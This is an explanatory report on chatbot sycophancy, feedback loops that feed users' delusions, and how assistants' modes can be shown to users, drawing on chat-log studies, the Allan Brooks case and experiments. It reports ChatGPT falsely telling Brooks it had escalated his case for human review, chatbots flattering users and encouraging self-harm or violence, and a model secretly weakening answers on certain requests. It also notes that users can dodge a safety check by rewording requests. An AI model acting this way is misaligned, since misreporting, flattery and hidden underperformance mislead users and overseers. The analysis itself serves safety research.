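The model predicts a greater benefit from warnings than Chandra and colleagues' model does. It represents an informed user by setting her response to flattery close to zero, which eliminates the feedback loop. This assumes that she can recognise and discount flattery, whereas in Chandra and colleagues' model she has to work out how much flattery there is.

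### What the simulated user can't do

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper bound on how well people could resist. If she is vulnerable, they argue, we shouldn't be surprised that real people are too. But the bound applies only to someone in her situation. She considers one question with two possible answers, hears no outside evidence and can't leave, and the bot's sycophancy rate never changes. A less logical person who can ask a friend for advice may do better than she does.

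Outside evidence helps a lot in the model. If the founder asks only a fully sycophantic bot, her tipping point is 50%. If she also gets one impartial fact from elsewhere for every claim from the bot, half of her evidence is impartial and her tipping point moves to 60%, the same as for a bot that is sycophantic half the time.

Leaving the conversation early also helps. Nobody who starts undecided can reach 99% confidence in fewer than twelve rounds, although ten validating claims are enough for 98%. But people may be less likely to leave a bot that agrees with them. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 1.8% of participants gave no final confidence rating when the bot confirmed their guesses, compared with 16.1% when it showed them examples unrelated to their guesses.

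That experiment also tested the argument on real people and on a question with many possible answers. In Batista and Griffiths' version of the theory, the bot gives examples that fit the user's current guess. These examples make each user surer of the guess she happened to start with, but on average across many users, they bring beliefs no closer to the truth.

In the study, 557 people tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their guess, rated their confidence and received another sequence. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because that sequence fits both the guess and the real rule.

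Among people who received random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Among those who used the chatbot with its ordinary behaviour, only 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. A chatbot can therefore make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, even when it has not been told to flatter them. However, the task took about five minutes and began with an example that makes the wrong guess likely, so the result is evidence of false confidence but not of a long escalation.

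The fixed sycophancy rate probably makes the simulation too mild. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, then added a user's wrong opinion. All three agreed with the wrong opinion more often when the user raised it over several rounds than when the user raised it only once. If this also happens in longer conversations, the sycophancy rate rises as the user becomes more certain.

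Two other assumptions make the simulation too pessimistic. It counts each claim as fresh evidence, but a sensible person would give the twelfth compliment on her business plan less weight than the first. The simulated user also starts undecided. Someone who gives the false answer a 10% chance needs 17 net claims to reach 99%, while someone who gives it one chance in a million needs 46 and would hardly ever voice it. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers all the rates but does not change the pattern across the four cases. Even so, the model is much better at explaining how someone might become certain of a plausible falsehood, such as the founder's, than at explaining the outlandish delusions that prompted the research.

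### How sycophantic are current chatbots?

Chandra and colleagues use a range of 50 to 70%, from a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, as a rough guide to the sycophancy rate of real models. This range is a poor match for the rate in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. Batista and Griffiths report that the Fanous study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases overall, but that models gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%.

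More recent measurements vary widely by model and topic. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested how often 17 models reversed their stance on a topic. The rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for the small model Mistral-7B. All eight closed models, whose developers don't release them for others to run, were at or below 17.5%. Across all the models, the rate was 7% for environmental topics and 32% for relationships and the workplace.

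Longer conversations can give much higher figures. In *FIGS* (2026), which scores whole conversations, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 251 of 390 sycophancy tests, or 64%. When given an instruction that emphasised facts, it failed 29, or 7%. But this instruction also raised its failures in a separate test of appropriate validation from 5.5% to 41.8%, so some of the improvement came with a loss of warmth that people needed. A more balanced instruction avoided most of this harm, and with it GPT-6-Astra failed 8.2% of the sycophancy tests.

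One model can score 64% or 7% depending on its instructions, so no single current rate can replace 50 to 70%. How people access a model can also matter. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the chat apps the public uses with the programming interfaces researchers often test, for four models including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The tests also measure different things. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) criticises researchers for reducing sycophancy to agreeing with users, reversing answers when challenged, or making errors that can be checked against a known answer. In the simulation, a sycophantic bot supports whichever view the user has just voiced. A reversal test can miss a bot that agrees from the start, because the user never has to push back.

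A closer match would be to present the same question from opposite sides and count how often the bot supports both. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* does this for moral conflicts, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that users try something similar by starting several conversations with slightly different leanings. The result would matter most for the less sycophantic models, because a true rate of 5% would be well below the one-sixth at which false beliefs can become self-sustaining in Chandra and colleagues' model, and 17.5% would be just above it.

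## Do real conversations with assistants escalate, and what drives them?

Some real conversations escalate over weeks until the user holds beliefs that do serious harm. The chatbot's earlier replies seem to sustain many of these escalations, because they stay in the transcript and influence later replies. But nobody has measured how often conversations escalate this way, and experiments on ordinary users have mostly found much smaller changes.

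### Nineteen chat logs

The most detailed study of such conversations is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Jared Moore of Stanford University and colleagues collected chat logs from people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They found these people through their own survey, referrals from journalists, and the Human Line Project, which supports people in this position. The final sample contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users, one of whom died by suicide.

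The researchers read the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message can contain, such as a claim to be sentient or a wish to hurt someone. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message against the codes, with the three preceding messages as context. The researchers checked 560 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 78% of them, only slightly less consistently than they agreed with one another. The table shows how often some of the codes applied.

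| What the message does | How often |
|---|---|
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said, to signal understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

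The study groups six of the codes as sycophancy, which together cover more than 70% of the chatbots' messages by one of its figures and more than 80% by another. The 37.5% is more informative, because this total includes restating what the user said, which good listeners also do.

Some of the patterns look like feedback. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. A feedback loop would make conversations longer, but devoted users might also both write romantic messages and stay longer, whatever the chatbot answered.

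The chatbots often failed to discourage self-harm or violence. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases. In about 10%, it encouraged or enabled self-harm. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The study gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%. The lower figure may be an error, since it nearly matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

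One user began writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character. This may be the clearest real example of mode confusion leading to an escalating loop. The chatbot was playing a role, and at some point the user began to take its lines as sincere.

The sample can't show how common any of this is. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, which is why all 19 users in the sample had delusions. They also had no comparison group. Chatbots may tell many contented users that their ideas are historic, and without those users' logs, the researchers can't tell whether 37.5% is unusual. Only four participants gave any demographic information, and the researchers had no diagnoses or medical outcomes. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and none were with the models people use today.

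### Which side sustains the spiral?

A sceptic could accept every number in the table and still doubt that the chatbots made anyone worse. People have long had delusions about radio and television, but that doesn't necessarily mean radio and television caused them. Perhaps these users would have got worse in the same way while writing in a diary, and the chatbots only repeated their ideas back to them.

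*The Dynamics of Delusion* tests this idea. It shares several researchers with the chat-log study and almost certainly uses the same 19 people. It fits two statistical models to the logs, one in which influence runs only from the user to the chatbot and one in which it runs both ways. The two-way model predicted the messages better, by far more than chance would explain.

This kind of evidence is called Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if the past of both predicts the second better than the second's own past does alone. This is weaker than ordinary causation because a third factor, such as a sleepless week, could affect both sides at different times.

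The improvement per message was also small. Across about 181,000 user messages, including the chatbot's influence made each message's label only about 0.8% more probable on average. The statistical result is so strong mainly because there were so many messages. But most of them contained nothing delusional, so a small average could still hide a large effect when it mattered.

A delusional message from a user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but half of that effect was gone before the chatbot's next reply. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, so it was the larger of the two after about two turns. Each side's effect on itself lasted longer still, with a half-life of about two and a half turns.

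Across the conversations, the chatbots' earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that their next message would endorse a delusion. The chatbots' influence on users raised the odds by a factor of about 1.5. The study compares the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user pushes it.

The tripling may overstate how much each delusional reply encourages the next, for two reasons. A conversation about faster-than-light travel tends to stay on that topic, so delusional replies may cluster because of the topic. The program that labelled the messages also read each one together with the three before it, so a delusional message may have made it more likely to label the following one as delusional.

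### Allan Brooks's three weeks

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a mathematical formula of limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the conversation took 300 hours and that Brooks spiralled for about three weeks before he broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

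Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes what happened after Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging delusions. When Brooks wrote that somebody needed to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". Brooks asked whether that was true, and ChatGPT replied that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

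None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to start a human review or check whether any automatic flags existed. He had worked there for four years and knew how the systems operated, but found the claims so convincing that he wrote to the company to check.

The assistant probably had not changed mode, though Brooks had good reason to think it had gone from partner in a discovery to reporter of an incident. For weeks it had given him the answers he wanted, and now he wanted a report. The content of its replies had reversed, but it may still have been agreeing with him out of the same habit. If so, users can't rely on asking an assistant what it is doing to find out.

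OpenAI already had software that could have spotted the problem. Futurism reports that automatic classifiers Adler ran on ChatGPT's side of the conversation marked more than 85% of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Nolan quotes him as saying that this signal was disconnected from the rest of the company's safety process. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff, they told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and how to manage its memories. In response to Adler's findings, OpenAI said that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT treats people in distress.

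Gemini's part in Brooks's recovery fits the flywheel idea, because a different chatbot starts without weeks of its own praise in the transcript. But we can't tell from one case whether that is why Gemini helped, and nobody knows what Brooks would have believed that month without ChatGPT.

### What repeated rejection does to Gemma

Researchers can't ethically push people into delusions to see which part of the loop matters, but they can experiment on the chatbot's side. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) did this with a different kind of escalation, studying replies from Google's open model Gemma and eight other models that read like distress.

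In the main test, the model receives a number puzzle that has no solution, such as reaching 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way. Whatever it answers, the scripted user replies "No, that's not right" or something similar, up to seven times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rates the strongest negative emotion expressed in each reply from 0 to 10. These ratings describe the wording and don't show whether the model feels anything. "I am deeply frustrated" scores 3 or 4, and replies that turn into capital letters and crying emojis score 9 or 10. A second model rescored 260 of the replies, and its scores were mostly within one point of the originals.

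The average score of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations scored at least 5, which the researchers count as high. Google's Gemini models also became self-critical, but in every other family, including Claude and GPT, fewer than 1% of these conversations scored that high.

The researchers then changed one part of the conversation at a time.

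| User's follow-up messages | What Gemma saw of its own answers | Frustration on impossible puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections | Everything | Climbs; about 80% of replies score high |
| "Continue", "Okay", "Go on" | Everything | Stays flat at about 1.7; almost no high scores |
| Rejections | A note that the earlier reply was omitted | Rises from 1.7 to 3.4; about 14% score high by the fifth turn |
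| Rejections | Everything, pasted into one long user message | Climbs to 5.7; 77% score high by the eighth turn |

The second row shows that an impossible puzzle doesn't make the frustration build up unless the user rejects the answers. In the third row, the user is as negative as before, but most of the escalation disappears when the model can't see what it wrote. The fourth row rules out the layout of the chat as the cause.

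This is the clearest causal evidence that an assistant's own messages can drive its later ones. The escalation came from a steady push by the user, which the model's own earlier replies amplified. The two couldn't have been provoking each other, because the scripted user never became angrier in response to the model. In the founder's minimal loop, this amplification corresponds to the share of the assistant's endorsement that carries over into its next reply, and hiding the earlier replies is like setting that share to zero.

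The drop from 80% to 14% may somewhat overstate the effect. The 14% is for the fifth turn, but Soligo and colleagues don't say which turn the 80% is for. If it is for the eighth, the comparison is unfair. Hiding the answers also removed both the emotional language and the record of failed attempts, and Gemma might have become just as frustrated by rereading calm but wrong solutions. Most model families hardly reacted, so the experiment shows what this mechanism can do in a susceptible model, but not what assistants generally do.

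The difference between model families seems to come from the later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The researchers gave models the opening of a reply, with no emotional language in it, and let them continue. The raw Gemma model introduced strong frustration in 2% of its continuations, and the finished assistant did so in 6%. The finished versions of Qwen and OLMo never did.

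Adding reassuring words to every message to keep Gemma calm helped only partly, and 10.5% of its replies still scored high. Training it to imitate 650 calm answers didn't help. Direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model pairs of answers and makes it more likely to produce the better one, did work. The researchers used 280 pairs, each with one calm and one frustrated answer to the same number puzzle. High-scoring replies fell from 35% to 0.3% on average across all their tests, including ordinary questions unrelated to puzzles, and Gemma did no worse at mathematics, science or reasoning.

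But the retrained model couldn't reliably recover once a spiral had begun. When the researchers had it continue from near the end of an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still scored high for frustration. None of the models they tested recovered consistently. A developer who tested only fresh conversations would conclude that retraining had fixed the problem.

### Memory by hand

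Some users carry a spiral from one conversation to the next. In the 19 chat logs, people devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot and to check the next day that it was still the same one. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would maintain its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into many new conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot told the user that they had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

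The user stores the chatbot's words and feeds them back in, so switching off the built-in memory would not have stopped this loop. Feeding the words back in also helps explain how a spiral could continue across mostly short conversations. The median conversation in the logs had 14 messages, although a few very long ones raised the average to about 82.

There is much less evidence on built-in memory. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda* suggests that persistent memory, along with mirroring and flattery, can turn a fragile idea into a fixed belief, but this is a clinician's judgement rather than a measurement. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI stated that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases but, as far as it could tell, not broadly. This is still the most direct evidence from a developer. An experiment that gave some users an assistant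 with memory and others the same assistant without it would be easy to design and would provide stronger evidence than either source.

### Training on what users like

The loop through training needs two links. Users have to approve of the behaviour, and the approval has to change the model.

There is good evidence for the first link. Batista and Griffiths review experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the flattering chatbot again, although it had made them more extreme and more certain. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 *Science* paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who similarly found that flattery made people trust and prefer the AI more, but also made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

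People may even prefer a chatbot that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Those who heard the case for the theory rated their chatbot more informative and more collaborative.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best evidence for the second link in the loop, since users' ratings probably helped make the model more flattering. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days, so the loop did not repeat. If OpenAI had kept the update and trained the next version on the new ratings, the model might have become even more flattering, or users might have tired of the flattery.

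The closest laboratory equivalent is an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers. The classifier amplified the bias, answering "more sad" for 65.3% of new groups.

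New participants then did the task. On each trial they gave a first answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. "More sad" made up 49.9% of first answers before they had seen any of the classifier's answers, and 61.4% by the last block of trials. The same procedure with people in place of the classifier produced no such increase.

The bias grew from about 3 points to about 11, nearly fourfold, in one pass through the loop. Runaway feedback needs more than one pass, but Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second classifier on the new answers. The gain also depended on how noisy the first answers were. When the researchers added a 3-point bias to accurate labels, the classifier reproduced only those 3 points. When they added the same bias to random labels, it answered "more sad" every time. A classifier that can't find a real pattern in people's answers learns their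 bias instead, because nothing else in the answers is predictable.

Ratings of chatbot replies are also messy, because people disagree about what a good answer is. This gives some reason to expect amplification when assistants are trained, though a binary classifier is very different from a language model.

### Can a chatbot strengthen what someone already believes?

The founder's loop needs her assistant's agreement to make her more confident. Short experiments disagree about whether this happens.

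In the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths, an ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence in rules that were mostly wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found a related effect among beginners solving problems with a chatbot. A highly sycophantic chatbot changed fewer of their wrong beliefs to correct or neutral ones than a less sycophantic one did. Leaving wrong beliefs uncorrected is a less dramatic harm than a spiral, but probably a more common one.

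Political opinions seem to behave differently. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no sign that the chatbot could make them more confident. This is a problem for the theory of mutual reinforcement, because a chatbot that tries to strengthen a view should do so at least as well as one that merely agrees.

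One possible explanation is that people have already heard most of the arguments for their own side on immigration, but not for a new business idea or a homemade theory of physics. The founder, for example, has never heard anybody defend her £40 price before. If so, an assistant's agreement is most dangerous when the user hasn't discussed the belief with anyone else.

A chatbot can create belief when it argues for something the user is unsure about. In a study by Costello and colleagues, chatbots that argued for conspiracy theories raised belief in them about as much as chatbots that argued against them lowered it. A later correction reversed the effect, so these beliefs did not show the hysteresis that makes a spiral hard to leave. But the participants had only just acquired the beliefs and had not developed them over three weeks and a million words of conversation. Instructing the model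 to give only accurate information removed most of its ability to mislead, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The longest experiment found that covert persuasion by a chatbot had almost no effect on people's political views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

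Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger of chatbots, because people don't have to sit through a persuasive conversation outside a survey.

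This is strong evidence against the idea that people slowly absorb whatever their chatbot believes. We can conclude much less about escalation, because the experiment had no feedback loop. The covert chatbot argued against the user's view and didn't become more supportive if the user became more convinced, so neither side could amplify the other. The founder's assistant, by contrast, gives her more support the more excited she is.

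The covert chatbot could also make its arguments only when the subject came up. Few people regularly discuss one economic policy with an assistant, so the arguments must often have been far apart. In the founder's minimal loop, four-fifths of an effect survives each turn, so only about 1% is left after 20 turns without reinforcement. Brooks and ChatGPT, by contrast, talked about his formula for 300 hours, so any effect was probably reinforced much more often.

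An average is also a poor way to detect something rare. If one user in 10,000 spiraled, a trial of 3,160 people would probably include no cases, and one case would barely change the average.

### How common is escalation?

Nobody knows how often conversations with assistants escalate, but counts of reported cases give a minimum. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a review by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues of 17 cases that appeared in the press between April and June 2025. In some of them, the person had started with ordinary practical tasks. The chat-log study cites a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. These numbers are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who were using chatbots, but they include only cases that a journalist reported or a doctor recorded.

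OpenAI gave much larger numbers in October 2025, when it estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users at the time. But the figure doesn't measure how often conversations escalate, because it includes people who were already ill and whose chats did them no harm, and it leaves out people like the founder, who is merely too confident about a business. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Outside researchers can't check OpenAI's figure without its data.

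Prior vulnerability surely explains part of the pattern. Nolan describes another ChatGPT user, Alex Taylor, who had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder before he came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. Brooks had no such history, but people without a diagnosis can also be vulnerable, for example because of isolation or lack of sleep.

Vulnerability and feedback are compatible explanations, however. The competing claim is that the chatbot's replies make no difference to the user, and the logs provide some evidence against this, though it is not decisive. If the replies do matter, a vulnerable person is someone for whom the feedback loop has a higher gain.

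A small difference between users might be enough to make a conversation escalate. With the assistant as critic, the founder's loop had a gain of 0.95, and a fifth of her excess conviction faded at each turn. Suppose another user is ill or has nobody else to talk to, so only a tenth fades. With the same assistant giving the same replies, the gain is 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05, and the user's conviction grows. An assistant could therefore be stable with nearly everyone and unstable with a few people, and a trial that averaged over thousands of users would find almost no effect.

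## How can users be kept aware of an assistant's mode, and how can that awareness be tested?

A developer can label a declared mode correctly because the software records which mode is on. The software has to infer a learned mode, so that label may be wrong. Either label works if people who see it can predict what the assistant will do next.

### What a user needs to know

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives 14 rules of thumb for designing machines that work alongside people. Its rule for modes is that a display should show the current mode, the system's behavior and goals in that mode, and what would make it switch to another. Under two related rules, users should be able to predict the system's next actions and see why it is making its current decision.

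For the founder, a label that follows these rules might read: "Writing mode: replies make the case for your plan. Changed when you asked for a name. To hear objections, ask for weak points." The words "writing mode" alone would help her much less, because she couldn't tell from them that the assistant will defend the £40 price when she asks about it.

The rules come from a review of 120 articles, and 21 practitioners tried successive versions of them on real designs. This is some evidence that designers can apply the rules, but not that users understand the resulting systems better. Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need testing in practice.

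### Four design options and their costs

A lasting indicator stays on the screen while the mode is active. It doesn't interrupt users, and they can still see it when they return from a break. But people stop looking at things that rarely change, as the pilots did with their mode displays. Users should notice a label on each reply more often than one in a corner of the window, because they are already reading the reply.

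A notice at the moment of change is harder to miss, but it soon scrolls out of sight. Anthropic combines such a notice with a lasting label. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated checks sometimes flag a request as risky, such as one asking for help with a cyberattack. Claude then reruns many of these requests on a less capable model, shows a notice of the switch and labels the response with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on that model until the user switches back.

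The checks also read memory, files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. When this happens, the user needs to know the reason for the switch as well as the new model's name, or they may spend time rewording a harmless question.

A third option is to ask users before changing modes. Claude's users can turn off automatic switching so that a flagged request pauses the conversation. They can then edit the message or choose to send it to a less capable model. This makes the change hard to miss, but it interrupts their work every time, and people who see the same question often may click through without reading it. Asking also works only for declared modes. The founder's assistant couldn't have asked permission to become a co-author, because it became one gradually.

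The last option is to have fewer modes. *When the Loop Closes* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a chat system that allows one mode per conversation. If a task needs a different mode, the assistant shows a banner suggesting a new conversation, then answers almost anything else the user types with the same banner. The user has to delete the conversation and open another.

Under such a rule, the founder's critic would never have read the investor page, so the page couldn't have softened the critic's judgement. But the founder would have had to copy the facts about her business from one chat to the other, and deleting the first chat would have erased the objections she had already answered. The rule is also only text in the model's instructions, and a model that has drifted may not follow it.

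Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how assertive they are, from showing nothing, to displaying information, to highlighting it, to stopping the user's work or taking over. They recommend the least assertive level that works, because a forceful but misleading interruption can badly damage people's performance. For an assistant, this suggests a label on every reply, a notice when the meaning of the replies changes, and a question only when the change would make the user lose something they chose.

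They also count any system that makes an inference as at least moderately assertive. The label "co-author" is a guess, unlike "Opus 4.8", which is a fact. If it is wrong, the founder may dismiss a fair answer as flattery.

### Should an assistant announce safety-related changes?

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against its use in developing the most advanced language models. According to the system card, the document describing the model's abilities and risks, the model would identify requests aimed at such development and limit its own effectiveness on them without notifying the user.

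Anthropic made the safeguard visible after an outcry. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

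Fortune (2026) quotes a mock reply by Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, in which the model apologises to a scientist working on Alzheimer's for "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI side of the work. The joke illustrates the best argument for telling users when answers are being weakened, which is that they need to know this to interpret replies correctly. A scientist who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately weakened will assume it is the best the model can do, and may abandon an idea that would have worked.

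People can also misread a change in caution. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users mourned the model, and some said that newer models had lost its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, by running each through 14 emotionally difficult conversations five times. The 2,100 replies showed no change in empathy, but the balance between caution and engagement had shifted. A notice that the assistant had become more cautious might have helped users interpret the change. But the comparison used small versions of the newer models, so it doesn't prove that every user who complained was mistaken.

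There is more direct evidence that disclosure changes how people take a chatbot's words. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which telling people in advance that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. In the founder's minimal loop, the same effect would lower her responsiveness to praise, which is what she needed when the assistant became a co-author.

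Autonomy and trust are separate reasons to notify users. One ChatGPT subscriber quoted by TechRadar wanted adults to be able to "choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance". With a notice, users still don't get that choice, but they know that someone else has made it and can take the question elsewhere. Once users learn that a company secretly weakens some answers, they have reason to suspect every poor answer they get.

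Notices may distress or stigmatize users. Someone who mentions self-harm and then reads that a safety system has flagged them may feel accused and say less next time. Wording can reduce this risk. OpenAI has used the message "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which describes the user as a suspect. A newer message says that the request "requires additional safety checks", and the help page adds that a notice doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation.

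The gentler wording is less informative, though, because it doesn't tell users whether their current request or a run of earlier ones triggered these checks. In the second case, the checks may apply to every request on the account, so a biologist could see the message while asking about holiday flights and not know why.

If every flagged message produces a notice, a person can also evade the safeguard by rewording a dangerous request until the notice disappears. They can do the same with an open refusal. Withholding the notice makes evasion harder only if the weakened answer passes for a normal one, in which case it also deceives everyone flagged by mistake.

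Finally, people may ignore notices. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 97.8% of the people who saw a plain label saying that they were talking to an AI remembered it at the end of the survey, compared with 79.1% of those who saw the disclosure of persuasive intent. People would probably ignore a notice more often if it appeared every day.

Most of these objections concern a notice's wording and frequency, so they are reasons to design it well, not to omit it. The notice should describe how replies will differ without diagnosing the user or revealing the exact trigger. It could read "Answers about medicines are more cautious for now", with an explanation available to those who want one. The case for giving no notice is strongest where a single successful evasion of the safeguards could do enormous harm. Notices for users in distress should be tested carefully, because bad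 wording could discourage a suicidal person from talking. OpenAI could run such a test with its safety summaries, which can make ChatGPT more careful in later conversations, by varying the wording at random and comparing how many people went on to seek help.

### Can an assistant report its own mode?

Users often ask the model itself which mode it is in, and *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* found that they also ask it what it can do. The model's answer about a declared mode is reliable only if the surrounding software has given the model the current settings. It's safer for the software to display the mode label directly.

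Nobody keeps a record of a learned mode, and the model's own description of it may be wrong. If the founder asks, "Are you still being critical?", the model answers from the same transcript that led it to act as a co-author, and "yes" is the agreeable answer. ChatGPT gave a false account of its own actions when it assured Allan Brooks that it had reported itself to OpenAI, which it had no means of doing.

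*Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether conversational systems disclose that they are AI, a much simpler kind of self-report. They did so less often when playing a persona, and less often still when told to stay in character. Every text system tested did so less than 1.5% of the time when instructed not to. A role can therefore stop a model from stating a fact it could easily state, so the model's account of a subtle drift towards flattery deserves even less trust.

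Software could instead ask about the £40 in a new chat with the same facts, as in the test for a learned mode, and alert the founder if the two answers disagreed. This would take roughly twice as much computation and wouldn't show which answer was right, but nobody would have to decide whether "co-author" correctly described the difference.

### Reading a mode from inside the model

Researchers can also look for a learned mode in a model's activations, as Lu and colleagues did with the assistant axis. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a live display of such measurements for ordinary users. The display covered six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B.

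For each trait, they had the model answer the same questions under two sets of instructions, one to show the trait and one to show its opposite. As with the assistant axis, the difference between the two sets' average activations gives a direction, **v**, that represents the trait. Whenever the user sends a message, the software takes the activations **a** at the end of that message and calculates a score:

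*s* = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

The score is how far the model's current state extends along the trait's direction, in multiples of the length of **v**. The software rescales it so that, for example, 1 means strongly sycophantic and −1 means strongly honest. The software can calculate the score before the model starts its reply, so it could warn users before they read any flattery.

Another model wrote traits of varying strength into a set of test instructions, and the scores closely tracked those strengths. But the founder's assistant changed because of the conversation, not an instruction, and the display looks weaker at detecting that kind of change. In simulated chats with an ordinary assistant, messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The messages may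 have failed to make the model sycophantic, or the score may have missed the sycophancy. Either way, these results give little reason to expect the display would have caught the assistant's change from critic to co-author.

### Rushby's method

Designers can look for mode confusion before anyone uses a system. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, explains how in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002). His example comes from a simulator study in which a crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet.

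The captain armed "altitude capture", which should have stopped the climb at that height. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot automatically entered a mode for levelling off smoothly, and this disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb with nothing armed to stop it. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as they flew through the altitude.

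Rushby's method has five steps:

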